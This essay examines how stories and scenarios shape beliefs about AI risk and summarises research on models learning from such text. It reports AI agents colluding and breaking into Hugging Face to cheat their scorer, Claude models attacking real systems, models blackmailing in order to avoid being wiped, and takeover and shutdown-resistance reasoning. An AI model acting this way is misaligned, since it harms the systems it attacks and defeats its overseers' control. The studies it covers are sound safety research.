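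Other critics object to using stories at all. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for offering parables, analogies and the tale of Sable instead of evidence. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* calls their argument urgent but "not well developed".

On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares concede much to such critics. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they say they chose the plot because it was "plausible and easy to write", and set it in the near future because a later date would have required more invention. They expect the real future to be full of odd details that readers would find confusing and hard to believe, so they call their story "more plausible, and thus less realistic". They rest their case on the arguments in the book's first part and use the story to show how those arguments might fit together.

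The needs of the story sometimes made events less frightening. Yudkowsky and Soares made Galvanic fairly careful "to provide a challenge to Sable". In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they add that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible course of events. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have jumped almost to the end. That would be close to Bostrom's sudden extinction, which isn't much fun to watch. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about AI, their story makes the catastrophe look slower and easier to resist than it might be.

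The video channel AI in Context has since retold the story without some of the inventions. In *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the channel explains that its Sable thinks in text and runs as many separate copies, more like today's chatbots. This partly answers Alexander, since the plot seems to work without the special chip technique. But the channel could choose any ending, so its version doesn't show that a real system would behave this way.

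### Hopeful accounts

The best-known hopeful account is "Machines of Loving Grace", an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei imagines powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and argues it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He also discusses mental health, poverty, democracy and work. The essay has no characters and little plot. Amodei thinks people who write about such futures often adopt a science-fiction tone that makes their claims seem unreal.

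Amodei says little about what the AI wants, because he set out to describe a world in which everything goes right. Readers who expect benevolent AI after reading the essay have mistaken its assumption for its conclusion. Amodei also runs a company that sells AI, though he wrote that most people underestimate both AI's risks and its benefits. In January 2026 he published a companion essay about the dangers, "The Adolescence of Technology".

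The AI Futures Project released a hopeful scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to monitor each other's AI chips, and they keep AI at roughly the level of the smartest people while it helps solve alignment. Guards and other AIs watch these systems closely because nobody is sure of the systems' motives. Around 2040, once people are confident that the AIs are benevolent, they give the AIs control over such things as nuclear missiles. The story has plenty of conflict, mostly between governments.

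In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander, who wrote a small part of Plan A, says that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while its rivals have to behave believably. He says the AIs begin improving themselves rapidly soon after the handover in 2040 "just for narrative flow", and that he would let them wait until 2100 if they asked to. The authors moved a discussion of how to share out the galaxies into a supplement because they feared it would put off policymakers in Washington. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, they left out things they considered possible because readers would find them too strange.

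The authors call *AI 2040* a recommendation and *AI 2027* a prediction, so someone who reads both will get the good future as a wish and the bleak one as a forecast. That may honestly reflect what they expect, but they also found the good future harder to write. Lifland says they tried for some time to write an ending to *AI 2027* in which people had a comfortable margin for safety, but couldn't make one seem realistic. He took this as a sign of how hard it would be to get governments to cooperate.

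The imagination gap could also explain this, since the Budapest students found good futures harder to describe too. After most of a year's work on *AI 2040*, its authors had a more robust plan that they thought plausible enough to aim for, which suggests that part of the problem was the effort it takes to imagine a good future. The Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning positive futures with technology* says positive visions are "in short supply" and offers to encourage them. *AI in 2035* calls for "vivid and lively narratives" to compete with stories of extinction and mass unemployment. More hopeful stories would make good outcomes easier to picture without making them more likely.

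### Five steps at 80 per cent

A takeover plot with five steps, each 80 per cent likely given the earlier ones, has only a 33 per cent chance of happening in full ("How stories change what people believe"). The race ending of *AI 2027* also depends on at least five events, and the table gives each the same invented chance.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
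| AI takes over the coding in AI research | 80% | 80% |
| Faster research produces a superintelligence | 80% | 64% |
| It has goals that conflict with ours | 80% | 51% |
| People see warning signs and race on | 80% | 41% |
| It kills nearly everyone | 80% | 33% |

If the last step has a 50 per cent chance, which is closer to what the authors believed, the total falls to 20 per cent. The least certain detail is the AI's motive, with a 15 per cent chance that it has the particular goals the authors gave it. Including that detail lowers the total to about 3 per cent.

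Added details can also make a story less convincing. Alexander thinks each twist in the Sable story gives readers another chance to decide that it sounds crazy. A step probably makes a story more convincing if it explains the next one, but may make it less convincing if it comes out of nowhere. A skilled writer will keep the steps that explain what follows and cut the ones that come out of nowhere, so readers may find it especially hard to notice how improbable a polished scenario is.

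The calculation is easy to misuse because it gives the chance of one route to an outcome, while most people care about the chance of the outcome itself. Suppose that whenever a step fails, there is an even chance that something else will have the same effect. Each stage then succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and the chance of reaching the same ending is 59 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this kind of argument when they expect any particular story to be wrong but think almost all routes lead to the same outcome. Similarly, a weather forecaster might be sure that winter will be cold without knowing the temperature on any given day.

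They suggest that ten or a hundred different stories of ruin would be even more convincing. That may be true, but people trying to write ten such stories could do so almost regardless of what the world is like, much like Yudkowsky's friend who goes looking for heads. Yudkowsky and Soares invite sceptics to write detailed stories that end well, and say that these tend to make AI unrealistically weak or easy to align. Judging that claim requires evidence about AI, which neither side can get by writing more stories.

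Sceptics can misuse the multiplication too. Anyone who divides the same events into ten steps instead of five, and gives each step 80 per cent, will get 11 per cent instead of 33. Alexander describes people who chain together assumptions about how long each stage will take until the danger seems a century away. He considers this a reasonable objection, but thinks it is hard to get the chance of disaster within a decade below 5 to 10 per cent. His estimate is a judgement rather than the result of a calculation. Still, even five steps at 60 per cent each leave a chance of almost 8 per cent, which is a lot when the last step is the death of nearly everyone.

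### What a detailed story can expose

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that anyone with a plan for AI should try to write a believable story in which it works. For example, someone who wants America to build advanced AI a year before China would have to say what America should do with that year. Someone who wants companies to be liable for the harm their AI causes would have to explain how liability helps when OpenBrain must either run a model it distrusts or lose its lead.

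The group also caught one of its own mistakes this way. In a draft of its next scenario, the United States and China agreed to a pause, but the group then noticed that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist. It added a crash programme to the scenario to develop that technology, and changed its real-world policy priorities. An essay in favour of a pause could easily have skipped the problem.

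The group also sees drawbacks in writing forecasts as stories. Probabilities are awkward to include, as in "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI". Readers can't tell which details matter, and writers may become more confident while remaining confused about whatever they glossed over. The biggest risk, in the group's view, is becoming attached to one future. A common remedy is to write several. The British government's science office describes five contrasting futures in *AI Scenarios 2030*, although the psychologist Philip Tetlock has found that scenario exercises can inflate people's probability estimates ("How researchers and policymakers can correct for the bias").

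Lifland also worries about making a forecast too dull. If something extraordinary has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month, an author who always writes down the most likely event will never include it, but it has an 84 per cent chance of happening at least once in five years. He thinks *AI 2027* probably had too few such events, even though each would have given critics something to mock. A realistic forecast therefore needs some surprises, and their presence alone is not a good reason to dismiss it.

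Predictions with dates also let people find out who was wrong. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that AI has progressed at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the speed predicted in *AI 2027*. Its authors had predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently hadn't happened. Their biggest error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion, though they suspect they chose a poor survey to measure it.

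The forecasters have moved their dates in both directions. After publication, Kokotajlo pushed back his median forecast for when AI will match top experts at nearly everything, from 2028 to about 2030. Then, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median for the automation of coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid 2028. Lifland credits Peter Johnson and a writer known as titotal with finding faults in the model behind the original dates, but he rejects titotal's broader doubts about the value of such work.

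Filmmakers don't publish corrections like these, and a forecaster who does deserves more trust. But the authors graded their own work, and most of what they could grade concerned the speed of progress. *AI 2027* had warned that its forecast was much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards, and the AIs' conflicting goals, the committee's vote and both endings all come after that date. The authors' record on coding is therefore only weak evidence that they are right about what goals an AI would have.

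### Whether stories persuade people about AI risk

Jasmine Sun, who interviewed Kokotajlo, described scenario forecasting as a method for "truth-seeking and advocacy". Researchers could test how well these stories work as advocacy by giving them to some people and something else to others. The closest tests so far used a public talk, short stories about smaller dangers, and plain arguments.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then Kestin, a physicist, questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. People estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 who answered both surveys, the average estimate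 rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change theirs.

Views changed most among the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject. Nine of them became more worried, and none became less worried. Of the ten self-described experts, two became less worried and none became more worried, but that is too few to mean much.

The survey had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from a wish to agree with the speaker, who was also one of the two researchers. About half of the roughly 180 people present are missing from the main results. Attendees had chosen an event with an alarming title, and nobody checked whether their new opinions lasted. Respondents also became more confident, which Kestin and Soares interpret as a sign of a real change in belief. But the AI Futures Project warns that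 vivid detail can produce confidence without understanding, and the survey can't show which of these happened. The event was mostly argument, so the survey did not test the effect of the Sable story.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment, led by Tabi Ward, that comes closer to testing the story form. In it, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short text about an AI danger, such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Some versions followed one victim, while others used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. Every version increased concern, and the ones about a single victim increased it more. The difference was 0.06 on the study's scale, with a standard error of 0.03, so it could be from almost nothing to about 0.12.

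People found the stories about individuals more vivid, and a statistical analysis suggested that this accounted for the difference in concern. But the researchers didn't vary vividness separately, so something else about those stories may have mattered. They measured how concerned people were, not how likely people thought the dangers were. The dangers were mostly misuse and faulty systems, which don't require AI to have motives.

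In informal polls of about 570 Americans, plain arguments did little to persuade people that advanced AI is dangerous. In the main round, 500 people estimated the chance that advanced AI would lead to extinction or a severe loss of human power, read one of eleven short arguments, and estimated it again. About 20 per cent raised their estimates, 15 per cent lowered them and the rest made no change, for an average rise of 1.3 percentage points. One of the eleven was a dummy consisting only of the claim that AI might contribute a lot to music, and people rated it among the most compelling. In an earlier round, where counterarguments appeared underneath, three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them.

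Arguments about ordinary human activity getting out of control raised people's estimates more than arguments about AIs with bad aims did. If decades of robot films had prepared people to believe in hostile machines, we might expect the opposite. But the differences were small, and the way people entered their answers affected the results considerably.

Comparing the 6 points at Harvard with the 1.3 points in the polls can't show that a live event or a story works better than an argument, because one audience spent an hour on the subject while the other read a short text, and they answered in different formats. A fairer test would randomly assign people to read the Sable story, the book's arguments without the story, a hopeful account, or something unrelated, and later ask what they expect an advanced AI to want. If the Sable story mainly made people expect hostile AI, it would have persuaded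 them of something its authors don't believe.

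## Why resemblance to fiction does not refute a danger

People who have learned that fiction is poor evidence sometimes overcorrect. Someone describes a machine that escapes its makers' control, someone else says it sounds like *The Terminator*, and the conversation moves on as if that had settled the matter. Written out in full, the reply looks something like this:

1. The danger resembles the plot of a film.
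2. Film-makers choose plots for their drama, whether or not they are likely.
3. So the danger isn't real.

The first two lines may both be true, but the third doesn't follow from them. They show only that the film is no reason to believe in the danger. For the film to justify lowering a listener's estimate of the danger's probability from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, studios would have to be 11 times as likely to make it if the danger were imaginary as if it were real, and it is hard to think why they would be.

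A danger can resemble fiction and still be real, because dramatic things do happen. A huge asteroid struck the Earth 66 million years ago and probably killed off the dinosaurs. In 1998 Hollywood released two films about such a collision, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*. The philosopher Toby Ord has said that they came out around the time that efforts to deal with asteroids were winning political support. A politician who voted against funding those efforts because the danger resembled a film would have been making a mistake, since the films had no bearing on how likely a collision was.

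Ord's remark appears in a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer skluug, who argues that people worried about AI should stop denying that it resembles *The Terminator*. The journalist Kelsey Piper, for instance, had told a podcast that in such fiction the robots develop "a deep loathing for humanity". But Skynet doesn't loathe anybody, and in the second film it attacks while people are trying to unplug it. skluug suspects that people deny the resemblance mainly to avoid sounding silly. The denial can backfire, because they then describe machines that might kill everyone.

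Matthew Yglesias, who had put the question to Piper, took skluug's side in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*. He added that most people remember the films for a time-travelling android who gets into fights, which does take up most of the screen time. So two people can agree about everything to do with AI and still disagree about whether the danger is like *The Terminator*, because one is thinking of Skynet's reasons and the other of the android.

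In the essay, skluug also overreaches in the opposite direction by writing that people tell stories about AI turning on humanity because it might really do so. Some writers may have had that reason, but they also needed a villain, and resemblance to fiction is not evidence for or against the danger.

### When a belief's origin matters

Philosophers have studied this kind of reasoning mostly in debates about morality and religion, where one side explains the other's beliefs as products of evolution or upbringing. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the general form. The premises are that a person's belief has a certain cause and that this cause has no connection with the truth, and the conclusion is that the person isn't justified in holding the belief. The argument doesn't show that the belief is false, since an unjustified belief can still be true. Kahane also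 points out that the argument may apply to both sides of a dispute. Someone who expects machines to be kind because she grew up with Data in *Star Trek* is no more justified than someone who fears them because of Skynet.

The first premise is harder to establish than it looks. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe the theory of relativity, but this is no reason to doubt the theory. An engineer might have become interested in AI safety after seeing *2001* as a child, then spent twenty years studying the subject. The film would be part of how she came to her opinion, but it would not be what supports that opinion now. An appeal to origins succeeds only if fiction explains the belief so completely that good reasons played no part.

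In a 1951 talk, Alan Turing said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, and he mentioned Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, which had described such a thing in 1872. Perhaps Turing got the idea from Butler, but he also argued that machines would soon outstrip us because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. To show that Turing was wrong, a critic would have to answer those arguments rather than point to the novel.

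McBrayer (2018), in *The Epistemology of Genealogies*, argues that a belief's origin can be evidence that the belief is false, whereas the usual view is that it can only take away support. In his example, a driver thinks her tank is full because the fuel gauge reads "full". If she learns that somebody has cut the wire to the gauge, she should stop believing that the tank is full, but she shouldn't conclude that it is empty. If she learns instead that the factory fitted the float wrongly, so that the gauge reads "full" when the tank is empty, she should conclude that it is empty.

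People who say that a danger must be false because it sounds like *The Terminator* are assuming, with little reason, that fiction is reliably wrong. Particular film plots hardly ever come true because they contain so many details, and a dull plot with as many details would be no more likely to come true. Hanson's advice to move estimates away from fiction's habits comes closest to justifying the assumption, since it is based on the ways fiction reliably differs from life. Applied to AI, though, that advice would cast as much doubt on the hero's last-minute victory as on the hostile machine.

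Pointing out where a belief came from does count against it when the person holding it has no other grounds. McBrayer borrows a thought experiment about a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. A historian who learns that somebody once slipped her the pill can keep her belief, because she has read the documents. Anyone with no other grounds should stop being sure until she has looked it up. Someone who expects hostile AI purely because of films is in the second position, except that she can't look up a superintelligence's motives. She should go back to whatever she would have thought without the films, which may be that she has no idea.

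### The science-fiction alibi

Scientists and policymakers have blamed science fiction when the public resists a new technology. Kitzinger (2010) examined this practice in *Questioning the sci-fi alibi*, drawing on interviews with both groups, official documents and media reports. She calls it the science-fiction alibi because it lets them dismiss people's worries as irrational without answering them. She also reviewed the research on fiction's effects and found no strong evidence for many of the harms they attributed to it.

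Britain's arguments about biotechnology provided a good test of whether fears of technology come mainly from fiction. Hughes and Kitzinger (2008), in *Science fiction fears?*, ran 20 focus groups with 133 people in England and Wales. Half the groups started with genetically modified (GM) crops and half with stem cells and cloning. Most then discussed the other topic and nanotechnology, or engineering on the scale of molecules. If fiction were the main cause of people's fears, we would expect them to be most afraid of the technology they associated most with fiction.

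The groups showed the opposite pattern. Nanotechnology worried people least, although it was the one they knew mainly from fiction, such as *Star Trek* and the comedy *Red Dwarf*. GM crops worried them most, but even when asked, they could hardly name a story about such crops, and three groups resorted to *Jack and the Beanstalk*. When somebody brought up *The Day of the Triffids*, in which plants kill people, another member of the group said the frightening thing was a multinational company profiting from crops that needed its own chemicals. Others mentioned the government's record on mad cow disease, or felt that nobody had consulted them. British newspapers also referred to fiction more often in articles about nanotechnology (26 per cent) than in those about GM crops (9 per cent).

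Three technologies are too few to prove much, and these three differed in other ways. People might eat GM food themselves, while many had barely heard of nanotechnology. The comparison still makes fiction an unlikely main cause of the resistance to GM crops, though it may have had some effect.

People also took fiction's hopes more seriously than its fears. They laughed at monster carrots and swarms of tiny robots, but several pointed out that *Star Trek* showed portable phones before anyone had them, and they looked forward to machines that would solve the problem of parking. Officials who worry that films mislead the public should presumably worry about this optimism too.

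The obvious reply to Kitzinger is that some people are mistaken and scientists are right to correct them. One of the 20 groups fits the stereotype. Its members had never heard of stem-cell research and guessed it involved plant stems. They got their idea of cloning from films, and thought a clone would be the same age as the original, think the same thoughts and blink at the same moment. When the researcher explained the science, they decided films had misled them and said scientists should educate people like them.

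No other group was confused in this way, and mistakes elsewhere tended to be optimistic. For example, some people believed that stem cells had already made face and limb transplants possible, an error that Hughes and Kitzinger trace to news reports as well as fiction. Correcting mistakes like these is reasonable, but it doesn't answer a question about who controls the crops. Kitzinger's own argument has a similar limit, because a scientist may find it convenient to blame films and still be right that GM food is safe to eat.

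Vicsek and Pinter think Kitzinger's account is incomplete because someone can see through a bleak film and still have no hopeful future in mind to compare it with.

### Campaigners against "killer robots"

Critics have made much the same accusation about autonomous weapons. Shortly before activists launched their campaign for a ban in 2013, Gregory McNeal wrote in *Forbes* that they relied on "scare tactics" centred on the phrase "killer robots". Carpenter, whose survey had found that the phrase made almost no difference, replied on the politics blog Duck of Minerva that campaigners were channelling a fear the public already had.

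One reader of Duck of Minerva had the opposite worry, that by reminding people of *The Terminator*, the phrase might make a serious issue sound like a comic book and give opponents an excuse to laugh at it. Carpenter replied that she had looked for an effect in either direction and hadn't found much of one.

For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter also interviewed leading campaigners in depth and observed the campaign's main events to explore how science fiction influences real politics. People in the movement had earlier suggested to her that the phrase "killer robots" was mainly a way to get journalists interested.

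Campaigners have a reason to deny that they wanted to frighten people, because admitting it would prove their critics right. And a name chosen to attract the press does use narrative appeal, even if the worry behind it did not come from fiction. But the objection that a weapon would kill without a human decision would be just as good if nobody had ever made a film about robots.

### The case that doesn't depend on stories

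The main argument about AI's motives is that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue the same means, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, gives a recent version. Most goals take resources, and AI systems run on computers that use a great deal of them, so a powerful AI would compete with people for what it needed. People also intend to stay in control of AI. A system may therefore have reason to resist them even if it doesn't otherwise care about them, because it won't achieve its goal if they switch it off or give it a different one.

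More computers would be useful to an AI whether its goal was to prove theorems or to cure malaria. The AI in this argument is indifferent to people, although Skynet's goal of avoiding shutdown would also fit the argument.

The main objection is that an AI may not have goals of the required kind. It might care only about an obscure branch of mathematics that it could study without bothering anybody, or it might not want anything at all. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, whom Cappelen and colleagues quote, asks why an agent couldn't "have an intellect without having any desires or motivations".

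Cappelen and colleagues reply that if an AI lost interest and flew off into space, its makers would build another that stayed. Companies want AI workers that pursue a firm's interests over long periods, often at the expense of its rivals.

This is a good answer to the idea that AIs will have no goals, but it doesn't show that their goals will be boundless. An AI that prepares tax returns needs only a computer for the afternoon. Companies also have good reason to want AI workers that stop when told to. The main disagreement is about whether companies can reliably build them, and the argument about useful means can't settle that.

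The same paper lists four ways in which people might survive:

- Scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy us.
- Governments ban research that would make it so powerful.
- Powerful AIs have goals that give them no reason to destroy us.
- People reliably detect and disable the ones that would.

Anyone who thinks the danger is unreal presumably expects at least one of these to happen. A film's plot has no bearing on which.

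### What investigators found about motive in 2026

Evidence about the motives of real AI systems has recently improved a lot. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, investigated. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most people would have said a few years earlier that these events sounded like a film.

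The agents' motive, however, would be unusual for a fictional villain. METR found that they broke in mostly to learn how their test was scored, so that they could trick the scorer into passing them. Early coverage, such as The Decoder's, had said that they were trying to steal the answers. Many had decided, often correctly, that their own tasks were impossible. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but they joined because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

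In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and that some joined the group to obtain infrastructure and login details that it could share. This looks like a small case of seeking resources as a means to something else. But some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which we wouldn't expect if each were pursuing only its own score.

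The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their assignment didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents they were investigating would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also relied heavily on the reasoning those agents wrote out as they worked, and an agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

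Anthropic's experience shows how much this can matter. In July it disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. The models kept describing their surroundings as a simulation, and the company at first accepted that they believed this. By September Anthropic had found a fourth incident and changed its mind. When researchers edited the record of the most serious case to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model, Claude Mythos 5, still mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

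Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. The company found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide what the models had done. One model stopped when it realised its target was real, but it kept attacking in most reruns, so its stopping may have been luck. Anthropic was judging its own products, and METR has since agreed to investigate independently.

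In both investigations, the agents did harm while trying to pass a test. Neither describes an AI that wished anybody ill, so the agents were much closer to indifferent AI than to hostile AI. Their behaviour is limited evidence about superintelligence, because the models had instructions to hack something and ran without their usual safeguards. Fiction may also have had some influence on their behaviour, since they learned from text that includes stories about AI ("AI systems that learn from stories about AI").

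### Which incidents become news

Most people heard about these events from journalists, who also favor dramatic stories. TechSpot reported that Anthropic's models "went rogue", although the company had found no sign that they were pursuing any goal beyond completing the exercise. The break-ins were news because they were unusual. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Newspapers won't describe the rest. But four in 481 million isn't the rate at which Claude misbehaves when it has the chance, because the search deliberately included huge numbers of transcripts from other kinds of work.

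One of the people who investigated the Hugging Face attack called it "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. That investigator had read far more about the attack than most reporters had, so the press didn't invent the alarm, either.

AI news as a whole may not be especially negative. Many experts believe that journalists, who often use pictures of the Terminator, have turned the public against AI. In a 2020 paper, Colin Garvey and Chandler Maskal used software to measure how positive or negative the coverage was, and found no support for the claim of a negative bias. In Brewer and colleagues' sample of American news, stories about progress also outnumbered those about a Pandora's box.

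Coverage seems to have become darker since. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund analysed 5,846 English-language articles from the year surrounding ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. In the six months after the launch, coverage rose tenfold and AI became more closely associated with danger. All of these studies predate the break-ins of 2026.

The average tone of coverage can also hide differences between topics. Reports of new products and rising share prices may make coverage cheerful overall, while the few articles about what AI systems are trying to do mostly concern systems that did something alarming. A regular reader could come away too optimistic about the industry and too pessimistic about the systems' motives. Better records of alarming incidents would help. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log them systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated for the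 "motives" behind them, ideally by independent researchers.

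## AI systems that learn from stories about AI

A screenwriter working in 1984 can influence a machine built in 2040, because companies train language models on enormous collections of text that include novels, film plots and decades of argument about whether AI will turn on people. If a model picks up some of its behaviour from this text, a story that writers chose purely for its drama could become slightly more accurate because they wrote it. Premise 4, which holds that the selection of stories doesn't track what is likely, would still describe the writers' reasons correctly, but it would be less accurate about how well their stories match what happens.

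### How a model could come to act like a character

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. To do this well, it has to learn what different kinds of speaker tend to say, including fictional computers. Its developer then uses post-training to teach it how to behave, and may tell it something like "You are an AI assistant". In situations that post-training didn't cover, the model may still draw on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave.

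A model can adopt a behaviour just from being trained on a description of it. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it replied in German. Models can also infer a character from indirect clues. In a 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi on the 80,000 Hours Podcast, the researcher Owain Evans discussed a model trained on details about a person, such as his favourite soup and composer. The model inferred that the person was Adolf Hitler and began to identify as him, although the training material would have passed a thorough safety check.

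Language models have learned the famous stories about AI. *SciFi-Benchmark* used a language model to recall the decisions of fictional machines from hundreds of works.

### Turner's hypothesis

Text about misaligned AIs might teach a model to pursue goals that people didn't intend, a problem called self-fulfilling misalignment. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind who writes online as TurnTrout, described this worry in March 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*.

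That text includes much more than fiction. Safety researchers publish detailed accounts of how an AI might deceive its makers, and Turner has noticed that real models often misbehave in ways that closely match these predictions. Transformer offers three possible explanations: the predictions were right, researchers find only the misbehaviour they look for, or the models learned it from the writing. A science-fiction author who commented on the article favours the first. On this view, fictional machines resist being switched off for the same reason real ones would, because they can't achieve their goals otherwise. Real machines could then behave like fictional ones even if neither had influenced the other.

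The clearest case in a commercial system involved research rather than fiction. While training Claude 4, Anthropic found that the model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from one of the company's own experiments, probably because researchers had published transcripts of the experiment, which ended up in the training text. Anthropic had to take extra measures to remove the behaviour.

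Turner told Transformer that self-fulfilling misalignment was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also takes it seriously. In a passage quoted in the forum post *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, he discusses how science fiction about AIs "rebelling against humanity" might lead real ones to rebel.

Some early experiments gave a model alarming documents in a short burst of extra training, which gives those documents much more influence than they would have if scattered across the internet. In the Alignment Forum discussion of Turner's essay, one commenter wanted researchers to try "randomly sprinkling doom text into pretraining data mixtures" instead.

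### Training models from scratch

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared four models that differed only in what their training text said about AI. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers replaced most discussion of AI with other documents. The third and fourth were trained on ordinary web text with about 1 per cent AI-written documents added, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs behaved badly in the third model's documents and well in the fourth's. These AI-written documents included news articles, research papers, science-fiction passages and summaries of film plots.

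The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions with two possible answers, one of which was misaligned but would help an AI, for example, gain power or avoid being shut down. One question, based on the passage in *AI 2027* where Agent-4 designs its successor, was whether the model would make its own successor loyal to the developers' goals or to itself. The extra documents covered the situations in about two-thirds of the questions. The researchers used the rest, which the documents didn't cover, to test whether the effects would spread.

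| Training text | Misaligned answers, situations the documents covered | Misaligned answers, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI made the answers considerably better, so what people ordinarily write about AI seems to have had a bad influence. But the documents about badly behaved AIs raised the rate of misaligned answers by only 6 percentage points in the situations they covered, and not at all elsewhere. A model that guessed would give the misaligned answer half the time, so even the third model was closer to random guessing than to consistent misalignment. Tice and colleagues could afford to train each model only once, and some of those 6 points may be luck.

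None of these four models isolates the effect of fiction, because the filter removed news and safety research as well as stories about AIs such as HAL. The researchers did test stories separately, but only ones about good AIs. For one set, they added a kind AI to each of more than 5,000 works of public-domain fiction, giving Huckleberry Finn, for example, a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. The stories worked much less well than the documents about high-stakes choices. The researchers report this as a negative result and suggest that too much of the fiction describes scenery and other characters, and that a small model may not be able to apply the example of a loyal friend to a question about deceiving its developers. The documents about high-stakes choices also resembled the test much more closely than the stories did.

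If stories about hostile AI are diluted in the same way, a robot-uprising novel may influence a model less than a few dry articles predicting the same thing. People mostly skip the dry articles, but language models are trained on them too. Drama could still have an indirect effect, because a popular film prompts many reviews, plot summaries and jokes, which can end up in the training text.

### Stories about admirable AIs

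Anthropic had more success with fiction. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) examined why some of the company's older models had resorted to blackmail in tests. In one scenario, an AI reading a company's emails learns that a man named Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair.

The researchers concluded that the models' safety training was mostly to blame. It consisted largely of ordinary chats, which taught the models little about how to behave when they could act on their own. In an unfamiliar situation, a model fell back on pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues think it treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act, an expectation that "most likely" came from science fiction. The scenario reads like a thriller, with a guilty secret and a threat to the main character's existence.

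In a similar test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often under its own name. The difference suggests that post-training had tied some of its good behaviour to the Claude character.

To change what the models expected of AIs, the researchers generated stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The stories, which weren't about blackmail, often described how an AI dealt with criticism or set boundaries in ordinary but difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 of them to a collection of documents about the constitution reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. A large, well-made collection of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

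This is good evidence that stories can improve a model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that darker stories caused the blackmail. To test that, the researchers would have had to train a model without science fiction and see whether it blackmailed Kyle less often. They also reduced misbehaviour across three tests from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent without using any stories, by training Claude on conversations in which it advised a user about an ethical dilemma.

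It is not clear why Anthropic's stories worked better than the one about Huckleberry Finn's companion. Anthropic used more capable models, and its stories explained why the AI acted as it did. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features of the stories mattered, and that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

### Whether later training swamps the effect

Critics said that publishing *AI 2027*, a story about a murderous AI, might help to create one. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* responds that post-training influences a model much more than pretraining does. Claude mostly behaves like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be, and not much like the Terminator. It also seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal rights, which is rare among fictional robots.

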